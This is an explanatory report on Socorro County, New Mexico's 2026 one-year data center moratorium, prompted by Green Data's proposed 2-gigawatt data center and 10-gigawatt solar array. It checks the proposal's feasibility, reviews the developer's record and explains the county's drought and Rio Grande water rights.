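# The Socorro County, New Mexico, data center moratorium and the 10,000-acre Green Data proposal

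## The county, the proposal and the sequence of events

On May 12, 2026, the commissioners of Socorro County, a rural county in central New Mexico, voted unanimously to start considering a moratorium on data centers. A moratorium would temporarily halt their approval or construction while officials study rules. Bowling reported in *New Mexico county officials approve process to consider data center moratorium* (2026) that the commissioners still had to hold public meetings and gather comment before deciding. On June 9, they unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium.

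Both votes came in response to a plan by Green Data, a Canadian company, to build a data center and a huge solar array on about 10,000 acres (roughly 16 square miles). Its intended partner was New Mexico Tech, the state university in the city of Socorro. Residents objected mainly over water. The plan stalled a week before the June 9 meeting, when the university announced that it and the company would not renew their preliminary agreement. Green Data's chief executive still defended the project at the meeting, according to KANW's *New Mexico county adopts yearlong data center moratorium*.

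Socorro, Texas, a city near El Paso, has a separate data center dispute of its own.

### The county and the main parties

Socorro County had 16,505 residents in the 2020 census, according to Paterson's *The Battle of Socorro (New Mexico)*, and is more than four times the size of Rhode Island. The city of Socorro lies on the Rio Grande near the Bosque del Apache National Wildlife Refuge, a little more than an hour south of Albuquerque. The village of Magdalena and the Very Large Array, an observatory of 27 radio antennas, are to the west. The first atomic bomb test, which some opponents of the data center brought up, took place about 40 miles southeast of the city in July 1945. Paterson reports that the middle Rio Grande had begun drying up again before a university town hall on May 19, 2026, and that later that month the US Department of Agriculture declared a natural disaster because of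 drought in several New Mexico counties, including Socorro.

Farming and ranching make up most of the county's land-based economy. New Mexico Tech describes itself as the county's largest employer. The county had deliberately gone without zoning, the local rules on which land uses are allowed where. The commission's chair said that many of his neighbors do not want anyone telling them what to do with their property (Bowling, *A Canadian developer's New Mexico data center pitch may be dying*, 2026). So when Green Data arrived, the county had no zoning code it could use to refuse a data center or set conditions on one.

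Four parties recur throughout the dispute:

- Green Data, which also uses the names Green Data Centers and Green Data Center Real Estate, is the developer. Its chief executive, Jason Bak, lives in Vancouver and comes from the renewable energy business. Neither he nor the company had built a data center before.
- Michael Jackson, the president of New Mexico Tech, defended the talks with Green Data as due diligence at a time when, he said, state legislators wanted universities to support themselves more. Any deal would have needed the approval of the university's governing board, the regents.
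- Joe Gonzales, a Democrat, chairs the county's Board of Commissioners.
- The Socorro Electric Cooperative is the local customer-owned power utility. Bak presented his plan to its trustees in March.

### Hyperscale data centers, rural land and moratoriums

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, typically drawing hundreds of megawatts of electricity or more, and companies now build them mainly for artificial intelligence and cloud services. The computers turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which a cooling system must remove. Some cooling systems evaporate water, which the operator must keep replacing, so a site's water needs depend heavily on its design.

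Green Data's plan was large even by hyperscale standards. Salas (2026), in *Proposed data center causes concern within Socorro, New Mexico community*, described a 2-gigawatt data center with a 10-gigawatt solar array. Running at full power all year, the data center would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours of electricity. In an August presentation for state legislators, Kinney (2026), of the Texas sustainability nonprofit HARC, put the use of all the data centers then operating in New Mexico at 1.6 terawatt-hours, about one-eleventh as much.

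Developers look to rural places partly for the land. Jim Matheson, who heads the national association of rural electric cooperatives, told SAN he expects rural America to get a disproportionate share of data centers because land there is cheaper and more open (*Why rural electric co-ops hope data centers can help keep rates low*, 2026). Light regulation may be another draw. The Texas Tribune (2026) quoted a commissioner in Hill County, Texas, who said developers had found a "sweet spot" with few rules and little enforcement, and were arriving faster than the county could respond. Hill County approved its own one-year pause on May 12, the same day as Socorro County's first vote. Socorro County had both the land and the light regulation, but Bak came to it indirectly. He had been discussing a data center at Spaceport America, a state-owned launch site farther south, and says officials there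 introduced him to New Mexico Tech's leaders in 2024. A Spaceport spokesperson said Bak had asked for the introduction.

A moratorium temporarily stops a local government from approving a particular kind of development while officials decide what permanent rules should apply. Santa Fe County, which adopted its own moratorium in the summer of 2026, described the period as time to develop permanent standards. A moratorium ends when its term expires, even if the rules are unfinished, unless the government extends it. Socorro County's moratorium covers unincorporated land, which is land outside any city, town or village, where the county is the local government. The city of Socorro and the village of Magdalena make their own decisions.

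### Project Jupiter, the example residents had in mind

Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre, 2.5-gigawatt data center for Oracle and OpenAI, is under construction about two and a half hours south, at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County. The county's commissioners voted 4-1 in September 2025 to issue $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for it, which give the developers a tax break without putting the county in debt. Estimates of its water use have since varied widely. Michigan Public's *Worries over water* (2026) reports that they began at a million gallons a day and that, after a change in how the site would generate its power, Oracle gave a figure of about 11 million gallons in total, recycled in closed loops.

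The speed of that vote angered people as much as the water issue did. The Daily Lobo's *Project Jupiter* (2026) dates the first announcement to February 2025, but state representative Micaela Lara Cadena said that she and her constituents had known of the proposal for less than a month when the commissioners voted. At the Socorro County meeting on May 12, David Mooney, a legislative candidate, praised that county's commissioners for listening, with Doña Ana County in mind as the contrast. At the May 19 town hall, Paterson heard speakers cite Santa Teresa as an example to avoid.

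### When the public found out

In January 2026, Bak and university leaders signed a letter of intent, a preliminary agreement to explore a deal. Bowling's *Attendees commandeer New Mexico Tech town hall* (2026) cites documents released under the state's public records law for the date. Residents at that town hall asked Jackson why they had heard nothing until March.

Accounts differ on how the news came out. In a June 2 statement on New Mexico Tech's *Proposed Data Center Information* (2026) page, Jackson said the university had brought up a partnership with a private developer at the regents' March 6 meeting. Press reports instead date public knowledge to Bak's talk to the electric cooperative that same month. Both accounts could be right. New Mexico Tech's *Board of Regents Minutes* (2026) record that the regents met in a campus ballroom with a public webinar, so anything they heard in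 open session was formally public. But few people follow such meetings closely, and the action items on the agenda that New Mexico Tech (2026) issued for the day included a geobiology degree and the aquatic center but not the data center. On either account, the public learned of the talks about two months after the signing.

Gonzales said the plan surprised the county government too and that "nobody had approached us", according to GovTech's *Locals Concerned About New Mexico Tech's Proposed Data Center*. He said the cooperative's meeting "let the cat out of the bag".

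Reports also differ on the date of a public forum in early May. Broadband Breakfast's *Socorro County Officials in New Mexico Agree to Vote* (2026) places it on May 6. The City of Socorro's *Public Forum Agenda* (2026) set it for May 5 at 5 p.m. in the council chambers, with the data center as the only topic. May 5 is the more reliable date because the city called the meeting. The university's much larger town hall on May 19 was a separate event.

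### Timeline

- January 2026: Bak and New Mexico Tech's leaders signed the letter of intent.
- March 6: The university raised the idea at a regents' meeting, by its own account.
- March: Bak presented the plan to the trustees of the Socorro Electric Cooperative.
- April 17: Residents, alumni and staff took their objections to the regents and asked for studies and public meetings, according to minutes from New Mexico Tech (2026).
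- May 5: The City of Socorro scheduled its public forum on the data center for this evening.
- May 11: A majority of Magdalena's elected leaders passed a resolution opposing the data center and the solar array.
- May 12: The county commissioners voted to begin considering a moratorium.
- May 19: About 200 people attended New Mexico Tech's town hall, where opponents kept Green Data from giving its presentation.
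- May 26: US Representative Gabe Vasquez's call for the county to adopt the moratorium appeared in a report by Bowling (2026), in *Vasquez calls for New Mexico county to approve data center moratorium*.
- June 2: Jackson announced that the university and Green Data would not renew the letter of intent. In the primary election the same day, Cari Powell, an opponent of the project, won the Democratic nomination for a seat on the county commission.
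- June 9: The commissioners adopted the one-year moratorium and began forming an advisory committee to recommend rules.
- July 9: Lara Cadena discussed state lawmakers' plan for a statewide moratorium bill in an interview with Davis (2026), in *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*.
- July 21: Sierra County, Socorro County's southern neighbor, adopted an 18-month moratorium while residents were protesting a Green Data proposal at Spaceport America, as Bowling reported in *New Mexico county adopts data center moratorium as residents protest Spaceport proposal* (2026).
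- August: Kinney listed the Socorro project as withdrawn.
- September 17: Deb Haaland, the Democratic candidate for governor, came out for a statewide moratorium on new large data centers, according to Jones (2026), in *Haaland’s eight-point plan takes aim at New Mexico’s data center boom*.
- October 22: Grant County, in the state's southwest, approved a one-year moratorium, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026).
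- December 2: Gentin and Bates (2026), in *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, reported that legislators were still working out how long a statewide moratorium should last and what rules should follow it. Their 60-day session begins in January 2027, so it should end before Socorro County's own year is up.

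## What Green Data proposed, and what it had built before

Green Data had not filed a formal application for the project, according to *Green Data*, an entry in Baxtel's online directory of data centers. In late May, Gonzales said the county had received little information over the previous months, GovTech reported. Most of what the public knows about the plan comes from Bak's talks and interviews and from directory entries. These sources give few details, but their main numbers are specific enough to check against one another.

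### The plan as stated

Another directory entry, Data Center Map's *Green Data Socorro*, has the fullest list of specifications:

- a data center with a load of 2 gigawatts (GW)
- a 10 GW solar farm, with small modular nuclear reactors as a possible addition
- a site of 10,000 acres west of Socorro Peak and north of Highway 60, the road from Socorro to Magdalena
- a construction start in 2026, with completion four to five years later

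The plan also included batteries. *Data Centers Can Work For Local Communities* (Robinson, 2026), a newspaper column sympathetic to the project, described 10 GW of solar "plus storage" and said Bak wanted something "cleaner and smarter" than the industry had built so far. Bak also expected to get most of the site's water from the air.

In Socorro, Green Data planned to act as landlord and supply power from its own plant, while its tenants, cloud or AI companies, bought and ran the servers. Data Center Map's *Green Data Centers*, a profile of the company, describes its business as commercial real estate combined with solar, wind and battery storage. Bak told the electric cooperative's trustees in March that the array would power the site in place of the grid, according to Bowling. At the June 9 county meeting, he again said the company was avoiding demands on local infrastructure.

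The exact site was never clear. An online petition from April 2026, *No Data Center in Socorro, NM behind M Mountain!*, put the data center behind Socorro Peak, known locally as M Mountain. The petition warned that a reactor and electromagnetic interference could disrupt the university's explosives research center, the Energetic Materials Research and Testing Center. Val Thomas, who started a petition against the project, told Salas that the area included ranches, federal land and ground used for explosives tests, and that residents had not seen an actual map. University officials said in late May that they had not selected a site. Baxtel lists the project as having "land secured", which is wrong because Green Data had a letter of intent with a university that owned less than half the land the project needed.

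A 2026 construction start was not realistic either. New Mexico Tech's *Data Center Town Hall* (2026) slides describe the project as being in an exploratory first phase, with several more phases to follow before any agreement. The university did not expect to update the campus on its findings until September. Its spokesperson, Katie Ismael, told the Santa Fe New Mexican that if the project went ahead, it would probably be after the county's one-year moratorium expired. Bak said the project could take years to start.

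In March, Bak proposed "the largest data center in the state", Broadband Breakfast reported. That is true among data centers operating in New Mexico, but not once those planned by other developers are included. Kinney lists 2.45 GW under construction at Santa Teresa, where Project Jupiter is, and 7 GW planned in Lea County. In May, Bak told the town hall that the project could be the largest "renewable-led" data center in the world. The array would have set it apart. BorderPlex Digital Assets (2025), a developer in southern New Mexico, said its search for 1 GW of renewable power by 2032 would result in one of the largest collections of renewable generation in the state. Green Data proposed ten times that capacity, and its schedule would have required it to install at least 2 GW a year.

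### Whether the solar array could run the data center

The calculations here and in the next part are rough checks using typical values. They do not come from Green Data or press coverage.

Five watts of solar panels for every watt of load makes sense because an array's capacity is its output in full sun, and its average output is much lower. The average over a year, as a share of the maximum, is called the capacity factor. In a sunny desert, it can reach about 25 percent for panels that turn to follow the sun. Ten gigawatts of these panels would average 2.5 GW, or about 22 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the 17.5 terawatt-hours that the data center would use at full power.

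The margin of about a quarter has to cover battery losses, perhaps a tenth of the energy that passes through the batteries. It may also have to cover cooling and other equipment, which might add 10 to 30 percent to the load if the 2 GW counted only the computers. But a data center rarely runs at its full rating all year. Kinney assumed 80 percent when estimating the demand of New Mexico's planned sites, which would put Green Data's average load at 1.6 GW.

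The batteries would have to be very large. A December night in Socorro lasts about 14 hours, so supplying 2 GW all night would take 28 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Allowing for losses and some reserve, the batteries would need to hold more than 30 GWh. A June night lasts less than ten hours, so about 20 GWh would be enough.

Winter is a harder problem than the night. In ten hours of December daylight, the array would have to run the data center and store 28 GWh for the next night, which takes an average of nearly 5 GW. In typical December weather, 10 GW of sun-tracking panels might average 3.5 to 4 GW over those hours. Spread over 24 hours, that is about 1.5 GW, or three-quarters of the full load, and a run of cloudy days would cut it further. Larger batteries would not help much, because the shortfall would last for weeks, with little surplus to store.

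So the project would have needed a second source of power in winter, or tenants willing to cut back their computing. The possible small modular reactors could have filled this gap. These are nuclear reactors of up to about 300 megawatts (MW) each, designed so that factories can make most of the parts. Two of that size could cover a shortfall of half a gigawatt. But each would need a federal license, and Data Center Map gives no number, model or date for them. They seem unlikely to have fitted into a construction period of four to five years.

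Developers of similar projects plan to use natural gas. Zenith Volts, which won county approval for a 1.24 GW data center project in Chaves County, New Mexico, plans gas generators as backup to its solar power, according to *Zenith Obtains Planning Approval for 1.24GW Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2025). H2Tech (2025) describes Data City, a 5 GW off-grid complex planned near Laredo, Texas. Its developer advertises round-the-clock green energy, but the plan combines wind, solar and batteries with turbines that would burn natural gas at first and hydrogen later. Bak's phrase "renewable-led" would also allow a similar mix in Socorro. However, the public specifications for Socorro include no gas plant, and adding one would have undercut the plan's main selling point.

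### Whether the array would fit on 10,000 acres

Ten thousand acres is 40.5 square kilometers. Manufacturers rate solar panels under light of 1,000 watts per square meter, about the strength of clear midday sun, and a good current panel turns 22 to 24 percent of that into electricity. Covering the entire site with such panels would produce between 8.9 and 9.7 GW under that light, still short of 10 GW, and would leave no ground for the data center, the batteries or a road.

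Real solar farms are much less dense because their rows need space between them to avoid shading one another and to let crews through. Mojave Project's *Transforming the Desert* lists Copper Mountain Solar, a complex south of Boulder City, Nevada, at 802 MW on 4,000 acres, or about 5 acres per megawatt. At that density, Green Data's array would take about 50,000 acres, or 78 square miles.

Green Data might have used a denser design. Jackson's June 2 letter, on New Mexico Tech's information page, shows that the type of array was still undecided. He mentioned two options, a "low-visibility profile" and agrivoltaics, which means sharing the land between panels and crops or livestock. Agrivoltaics usually needs more space. A low-profile array could save a great deal of land if its panels lay nearly flat and close to the ground, with narrow aisles between them. If 23-percent-efficient panels covered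 80 percent of the ground, each megawatt would need about 1.3 acres. But flat panels cannot follow the sun, so their capacity factor in central New Mexico would be closer to 20 percent.

The table applies each layout to the whole site. The average output is based on a capacity factor of 20 percent for the two flat layouts and 25 percent for the conventional solar farm.

| Layout | Acres per MW | Land for 10 GW | Capacity on 10,000 acres | Average output on 10,000 acres |
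|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels edge to edge, no gaps | 1.0–1.1 | 10,300–11,200 acres | 8.9–9.7 GW | 1.8–1.9 GW |
| Dense, low-profile array | 1.3 | 13,400 acres | 7.4 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Density of Copper Mountain Solar | 5.0 | 50,000 acres | 2.0 GW | 0.5 GW |

A conventional solar farm on the site would therefore supply about a quarter of what a 2 GW data center uses at full load. The dense layout would average 1.5 GW over the year, nearly matching the 1.6 GW that the data center would draw at 80 percent of capacity. But in December, flat panels in this part of the state get only about half their average sunlight, so the winter shortfall would be worse than with panels that track the sun.

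The buildings and batteries would also take up land. Zenith's plan sets aside 300 acres for a 1.24 GW data center and 250 acres for batteries. At the same ratio, a 2 GW data center and its batteries would need nearly 900 acres, which would reduce the dense array to about 6.7 GW.

Developers sometimes state the combined rating of a solar project's panels and sometimes the smaller amount of power its equipment can send out. If Green Data's 10 GW was the panel rating and Copper Mountain's 802 MW is the output rating, the comparison overstates the land Green Data would need, perhaps by a quarter or a third. A conventional array would still need more than 35,000 acres.

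Green Data's proposal allowed 5 acres for each megawatt of data center. Data City's 50,000 acres work out to 10 acres per megawatt, and Zenith's 8,500 acres to almost 7, even though both of those developers planned to burn gas as well.

The array would have had to be smaller or the site larger. Jackson wrote in his letter that a project of this scale would benefit from a continuous block of about 16 square miles, which is the same 10,000 acres. That makes it less likely that the 10,000 acres covered only a first stage, or that part of the array would have stood elsewhere. Nobody seems to have explained the mismatch publicly before the university let the agreement lapse.

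### The promised jobs and income

Bak's main promise on jobs was a factory to make the project's solar panels. He told Bowling it could employ as many as 580 people, and offered it as an answer to the complaint that data centers create few jobs. He said he was already thinking about a second factory.

The array would have given such a plant plenty of work. Ten gigawatts is about 17 million panels of 600 watts each, so finishing in five years would mean making and installing more than 9,000 a day. But someone would have to finance, build and equip the factory first, which would either delay the array or force Green Data to buy its first panels elsewhere. Once the array was complete, the 580 jobs would depend on other customers. Bak expected "very significant demand", but Bowling's report does not mention any buyer or manufacturing partner.

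At the June 9 meeting, Bak said the data center would bring $50 million a year in local economic impact "at full operation". KANW's report cites no study for the figure and does not break it down into wages, taxes, rent and local purchases. "Economic impact" can include money that passes through a county without staying there. If all $50 million reached residents, it would come to about $3,000 a year for each person in Socorro County. The same amount would pay 580 workers about $86,000 each, though Bak did not say whether the total included the factory.

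For comparison, Oracle (2026) expects Project Jupiter to create about 4,000 construction jobs and up to 1,500 permanent ones "onsite or in the community". This is also a company's forecast, but unlike Bak's published figures, it separates temporary jobs from permanent ones.

The distinction matters for data centers because most of the work comes during construction. Eric Olivas, a county commissioner in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, told the Santa Fe New Mexican that he doubted their long-term value because they employ relatively few people full time, but he found the benefit to construction workers "compelling". He had heard that electricians who used to travel for most of the year could find steadier work at Meta's data center in Los Lunas, between Albuquerque and Socorro. The petition against the Socorro project was more critical of Los Lunas. It predicted that Green Data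 would bring in outside workers, many of whom would live in neighboring Valencia County because Socorro has so little housing.

The air-to-water system was the least proven part of the plan, but Bak saw another benefit in it. Robinson wrote that if the system worked in Socorro, it could become a global model and make the town a center for commercializing the technology.

### Money, tenants and paperwork

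A project of this size would have needed a lot of outside money. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb estimates that the shell of a data center suitable for AI costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt. Servers and AI chips bring the total to $21 million to $31 million per megawatt. At 2 GW, the shell would cost $16 billion to $28 billion, and the whole data center $42 billion to $62 billion. Tenants were to supply the servers and chips, so Green Data's share would have been closer to the lower range, but it would also have had to pay for the solar array and the batteries.

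Press reports and directory entries on the project name no lender, investor or tenant. The tenant matters most because a long lease with a large technology company gives lenders reason to expect repayment. Some local governments also want to see a tenant. The Real Deal (2025) reported that SB Energy, a company owned by SoftBank, plans a $3 billion data center beside one of its solar farms in Milam County, Texas. County officials said they would not consider a tax abatement until SB Energy had signed a tenant.

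Projects that get built often have no tenant this early. Zenith was still looking for partners when Chaves County approved its plan, and OpenAI and Oracle publicly committed to Project Jupiter only after Doña Ana County's vote. SB Energy, though, already had a large solar farm next to its site, while Green Data had neither a power plant nor a site to show a prospective tenant.

The company's supporting documents were just as sparse. According to Paterson, New Mexico Tech's alumni association complained to the regents before the May 19 town hall about the lack of feasibility and engineering studies and unknown financial facts. The university's slides from that evening list energy, finances and infrastructure among the subjects it still had to investigate. Green Data never got to give its presentation.

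Robinson took a more generous view of these gaps. She said the university had agreed only to explore the idea, in a process that could take a year and would examine the objections residents had already raised. She thought a town full of scientists and engineers was a good place to do that. She had once been spokesperson for a utility's geothermal project that failed because of poor communication and public opposition, and she thought data center developers were making the same mistake. Her argument is a fair defense of the university, since an exploratory phase is meant for feasibility studies, but a weaker defense of Green Data. Checking whether 10 GW of panels fits on 10,000 acres takes a few minutes, and the company had been promoting those numbers since March.

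### Murphysboro, Harvard and the question of experience

Bak told the cooperative's trustees in March that his company had been "developing data centers" for six years. The company had been trying to, but Bowling found that neither it nor Bak had completed one, and Bak did not dispute the finding.

Bowling confirmed that Bak has a degree in applied physics from Simon Fraser University in Canada. Bak once led Finavera Renewables, and by 2016 he was running another company, Solar Alliance. That year Will Stephens, the mayor of Murphysboro, Illinois, read a press release about Solar Alliance. According to the release, the company was working with the Clinton Foundation on a solar project and a retraining program for unemployed coal workers in the area. Murphysboro, which has about 7,000 people, was losing coal jobs, so Stephens asked the company whether it would invest there.

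Solar Alliance proposed to overhaul a packaging factory whose closure in the early 2000s eliminated 100 jobs. The plan came to include a solar array that would power a cryptocurrency mine, a building full of computers that earn digital currency by performing calculations. The actor William Shatner endorsed it in 2018. NuYen, another of Bak's companies, was to run the mine but never built it. During the pandemic, the factory was briefly the headquarters of One Touch Medical, which Bak said he had formed to deliver masks, COVID-19 tests and other safety equipment to Canada.

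In 2021 Green Data bid on part of the former Motorola campus in Harvard, Illinois, several hours from Murphysboro, to build a solar-powered data center there. Stephens, who learned of the bid from a newspaper, told Bowling he was amazed that a company that could not keep the grass mowed in Murphysboro was trying to buy a site of hundreds of acres. The Harvard deal had fallen through by 2022, and the Murphysboro project ended in 2023. Stephens called Bak's record "all style and no substance".

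Bak disagrees that these were failures. He compared a developer's portfolio to planted seeds, only some of which grow, and said the mayor did not understand this. He called the move from cryptocurrency to data centers a "pivot" that other companies in the business had also made, because they already had access to power. His chief of staff, Oded Orgil, preferred the word "evolution". Bak said that the local utility in Murphysboro could not provide enough power, that the building there was unusable without "effectively starting over", and that problems with its foundation had changed the project's economics.

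This account is partly plausible, since energy developers drop many projects and a bad foundation is a good reason to abandon an old factory. But the explanation about power is odd for a project promoted as solar-powered, because it means the mine still depended on the local utility. Bak also promoted each project before he had what it needed. In Murphysboro, he lacked a usable building and enough electricity. In Harvard, he announced a data center on a campus he never managed to buy, and in Socorro, he presented one before anyone had assembled the land.

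Bak's best evidence of success is the wind farms he told Bowling he had developed in Ireland and British Columbia. If he took those through permits, financing and construction, the experience would be useful for a project that was largely a power plant. Bowling does not report their size or how much of the work Bak did, so it is hard to judge how well they would have prepared him for a 10 GW array.

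After the May town hall, Bak also cited his colleagues' experience, telling Bowling that other Green Data executives had built numerous data centers around the country. He said he had designed one himself, but it was never built. Baxtel's profile of the company credits its leaders with overseeing the development of more than $20 billion in assets, but does not list those assets. If that figure is right, the total from their whole careers is about what the shell in Socorro would cost. Bak also argued that founders learn by doing, and gave the example of Elon Musk, who had no experience building rockets before he started.

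Gonzales was not persuaded and told Bowling that the company was "too green — not proven or anything." Jackson was less blunt, but his June 2 letter set a condition that Green Data could not quickly meet. He wrote that a working data center of similar design, in operation long enough to provide real performance data, mattered most for reopening talks.

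## Where Socorro County's water comes from and who may use it

Parts of the San Acacia reach, the stretch of the Rio Grande that runs through Socorro County, went dry on March 27, 2026, the same month Bak presented his plan to the electric cooperative. That was the earliest drying in three decades, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Consecutive years of extreme drought and earliest snowmelt on record create challenges* (2026). The bureau, a federal agency, runs several of the river's dams.

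Water would probably have been the main worry about a data center in Socorro County in any year. Most of the county's farms depend on the river, and nobody can get a new right to take water from it. A large new user has to take over someone else's existing water right.

### The river and the wells

The Rio Grande crosses Socorro County from north to south and then fills Elephant Butte Reservoir, which lies mostly in Sierra County. Local rain adds little for most of the year. The New Mexico Office of the State Engineer, which administers the state's water rights, put average precipitation in Socorro and Sierra counties at 8 to 18 inches a year, most of it from storms between July and September.

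The Middle Rio Grande Conservancy District, a public irrigation agency, carries river water to farms through its canals. Farming in the valley is one of the largest uses of water in Socorro and Sierra counties, along with riverside vegetation and evaporation from Sierra County's reservoirs, according to the New Mexico Office of the State Engineer's 2003 *Socorro-Sierra Regional Water Plan*.

Towns and ranches depend mainly on groundwater. The city of Socorro uses wells and springs near Socorro Peak. Magdalena has less backup supply, and ran out of water in June 2013 when its only working well failed.

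Socorro County's non-farm water uses were small in 2000, according to the New Mexico Office of the State Engineer's *Summary of water use in acre-feet, in Socorro county, 2000*. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. Businesses with their own supply pumped 1,274 acre-feet that year, and household wells pumped 457. Industry with its own supply used less than 2 acre-feet, or about 600,000 gallons. These figures are old, but they show that the county had almost no industrial water use for a data center to add to.

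More recent figures cover larger areas. *Water Use in the Southwest Region* (Valdez, 2025), a talk for a water workshop, put irrigation at 78 percent of New Mexico's water use in 2020 and public water systems at 8 percent. In a four-county region that includes Catron County, Socorro County's western neighbor, irrigation took 88 percent. A big new user buying water in rural New Mexico is therefore likely to buy it from a farm.

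The river and the aquifer beside it exchange water, so wells are not a separate supply. The US Geological Survey (USGS) water budget for the Socorro Basin included stream losses along with recharge and the groundwater flowing in and out. A well near the river can draw water that would otherwise reach the river, although the effect may take years to appear.

Less water also refills the aquifer when the river is dry. Eusebio Ingol Blanco, a water resources engineer at New Mexico State University, told Michigan Public that this was causing groundwater in Doña Ana County, farther south, to fall by more than one or two feet a year. Levels around Socorro may not be falling at the same rate, because the geology and the amount of pumping differ.

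### The river in 2026

The shortage began with a poor winter snowpack. In mid-April, the snowpack in the Rio Grande's headwaters held 13 percent of the median amount of water for the date, and the snowpack in the Rio Chama basin, which feeds the river from northern New Mexico, held 4 percent. Bureau of Reclamation staff reported that most reservoirs on the two rivers were less than 15 percent full. Later that month, *Water Update (04/22/26)* (Tara and Fleck, 2026) reported that the flow at Albuquerque was the lowest for the time of year in half a century.

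The forecast was worse for Socorro County than for places upstream. The Bureau of Reclamation's *2026 Rio Grande Annual Operating Plan* (2026) lists expected runoff from March through July as 68,000 acre-feet, or 14 percent of the median, at Otowi, north of Albuquerque, and minus 120,000 acre-feet at San Marcial, near the county's southern end. The forecasts can be negative because they adjust for what upstream reservoirs store and release. The San Marcial figure most likely means that forecasters expected farms, plants and evaporation to use all the natural runoff and some stored water.

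Officials warned of dry conditions at the height of the data center dispute. On May 12, the day of the county commission's first vote, the Middle Rio Grande Conservancy District published *Water Managers Brace for Dry Conditions Along Sections of the Rio Grande* (2026), telling the public to expect more drying. On May 20, the day after New Mexico Tech's town hall, the Office of the Governor of New Mexico announced an executive order on the drought in *Governor declares statewide drought and severe fire conditions* (2026) and cited record low runoff.

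The federal disaster declaration of late May lets farmers and ranchers apply for emergency loans, for instance to replace livestock or refinance debts, but it does not supply water or restrict anyone's use of it. In a notice on May 26, USDA (2026) listed Socorro among the counties where severe drought had lasted at least eight weeks or had become extreme. USDA (2026) had already announced the same designation for Socorro and 20 other counties on April 20, with the same December 10 deadline for loan applications.

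The summer was as dry as forecast. In early August, 82 miles of the river were dry, including about 48 miles below San Acacia, Anne Marken of the conservancy district said in *Rio Grande in Albuquerque dry from Paseo del Norte* (Haslett, 2026). The yearly average is about 37 miles. Rain did not help much because the parched ground soaked up more of it than usual. By August 30, the dry stretches between Cochiti and Elephant Butte reservoirs totaled 112.4 miles, according to Source NM's *Rio Grande in Albuquerque reaches historic dryness level* (2026). The previous record, in monitoring since 2007, was 78.9 miles in 2025.

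Heavy September rain then more than tripled the water in Elephant Butte, and by mid-October the river was flowing without a break through the middle valley (Haslett, 2026, *Rio Grande flowing continuously through Middle Valley after nearly 6 months*). That was a real recovery, but it followed three dry years in a row, and the reservoir had been so low that most of it was still empty. The recovery also came four months after the county adopted its moratorium. Residents and commissioners had good reason to expect a very bad summer when they were debating the project.

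### Who gets water in a shortage

A water right in New Mexico is a legal entitlement to use a set amount of water for a set purpose. The state ranks rights by age, under a system called prior appropriation. Whoever put the water to use first has the senior right. In a shortage, the holder of a senior right can take the full amount before a junior holder gets anything. Holders can eventually lose a right they leave idle.

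In August 2026, the water entering the middle valley met only the needs of six Pueblos, the Native American communities whose water rights are the oldest on this part of the river. The district cut off everyone else, Marken told Haslett, and some farmers around Albuquerque had been waiting more than 100 days for water. All six Pueblos have priority over Socorro County's farmers and are also upstream of them.

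The Rio Grande Compact, a 1938 agreement that divides the river among Colorado, New Mexico and Texas, also limits water use. Each year, New Mexico must deliver an amount of water to Elephant Butte Reservoir that depends on the flow at Otowi. Farmers in southern New Mexico and Texas use the water released from the reservoir. Socorro County lies between Otowi and the reservoir, so if a new user there consumes water that would have reached the reservoir, the state must make up the difference or fall behind on its deliveries.

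In late November, New Mexico officially owed 132,000 acre-feet of water under the Rio Grande Compact, according to Fleck (2026), in *Rio Grande Compact Status Update*. The compact generally caps this debt at 200,000 acre-feet. The autumn rain gave the state a chance to erase almost all of it. Hannah Riseley-White, director of the Interstate Stream Commission, the state agency responsible for the compact, expected the state to end the year between a debt of 4,000 acre-feet and a very small credit, depending on how fast dam operators could move water from upstream reservoirs to Elephant Butte.

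The compact also generally bars New Mexico from storing more river water in reservoirs built after 1929 when Elephant Butte and Caballo, the next reservoir downstream, together hold less than 400,000 acre-feet of usable water. In April 2026 they held about 265,000. The rule applies to El Vado Reservoir on the Rio Chama, where the conservancy district would normally store spring runoff for its farmers. Safety problems at the dam had already limited El Vado to about 13 percent of its capacity, so the district would have had little water to release in summer even after a good spring runoff.

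### How a large new user gets water

The state considers the Rio Grande fully appropriated, which means the river has no water left for new rights. Anyone who wants river water must buy or lease an existing right, according to the New Mexico Office of the State Engineer. Since 1956, the State Engineer has also required large new groundwater users in the middle valley to offset the effect of their pumping on the river, usually by acquiring and retiring river rights.

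Buying a right does not by itself let a company use the water for a data center. The State Engineer must approve the change, broadly as follows:

1. The buyer finds someone willing to sell or lease a right, and checks how old it is and how much water the owner has really used.
2. The buyer applies to the State Engineer to change what the water is for, where people use it or where they take it from.
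3. The buyer publishes a notice of the application in a newspaper. Anyone who expects the change to harm their own water right, or the public welfare, can file a protest.
4. The State Engineer considers whether the change would impair other rights, conflict with water conservation or damage the public welfare. If there are protests, a hearing comes first.
5. Anyone in the case who disagrees with the decision can appeal to a district court.

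A buyer can usually transfer less water than the seller took. Part of the water a farmer spreads on a field runs back to the river or sinks into the aquifer, where other people use it. The State Engineer normally lets the buyer transfer only what the crops consumed. For farmland in the middle valley, the usual allowance is about 2.1 acre-feet a year for each acre.

### Project Jupiter and the sod farm

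People have objected to such a purchase in Doña Ana County, where the developers of Project Jupiter bought the water rights of a sod farm near Sunland Park. Those rights allow the use of 2,400 acre-feet of groundwater a year. State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson told Michigan Public that the project was "just taking a water right that exists" and using it for something else. She believes it would not take water away from farmers.

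The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group based in Tucson, filed a protest with Anderson's office, arguing that the project increased the risk of New Mexico violating the compact. Colin Cox, a lawyer for the group, pointed out that the sod farm had not been using its full allotment, and asked whether the rest was "just water on paper". The developers said their total use would stay below the farm's historic levels.

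Anderson is correct that the purchase creates no new right, but the effect on the aquifer depends on how much water is actually pumped. If the farm had recently used a quarter of its allotment and the data center used half, pumping would double without exceeding the right. The developers' promise does not rule this out, because "historic levels" could mean the farm's use in its busiest years.

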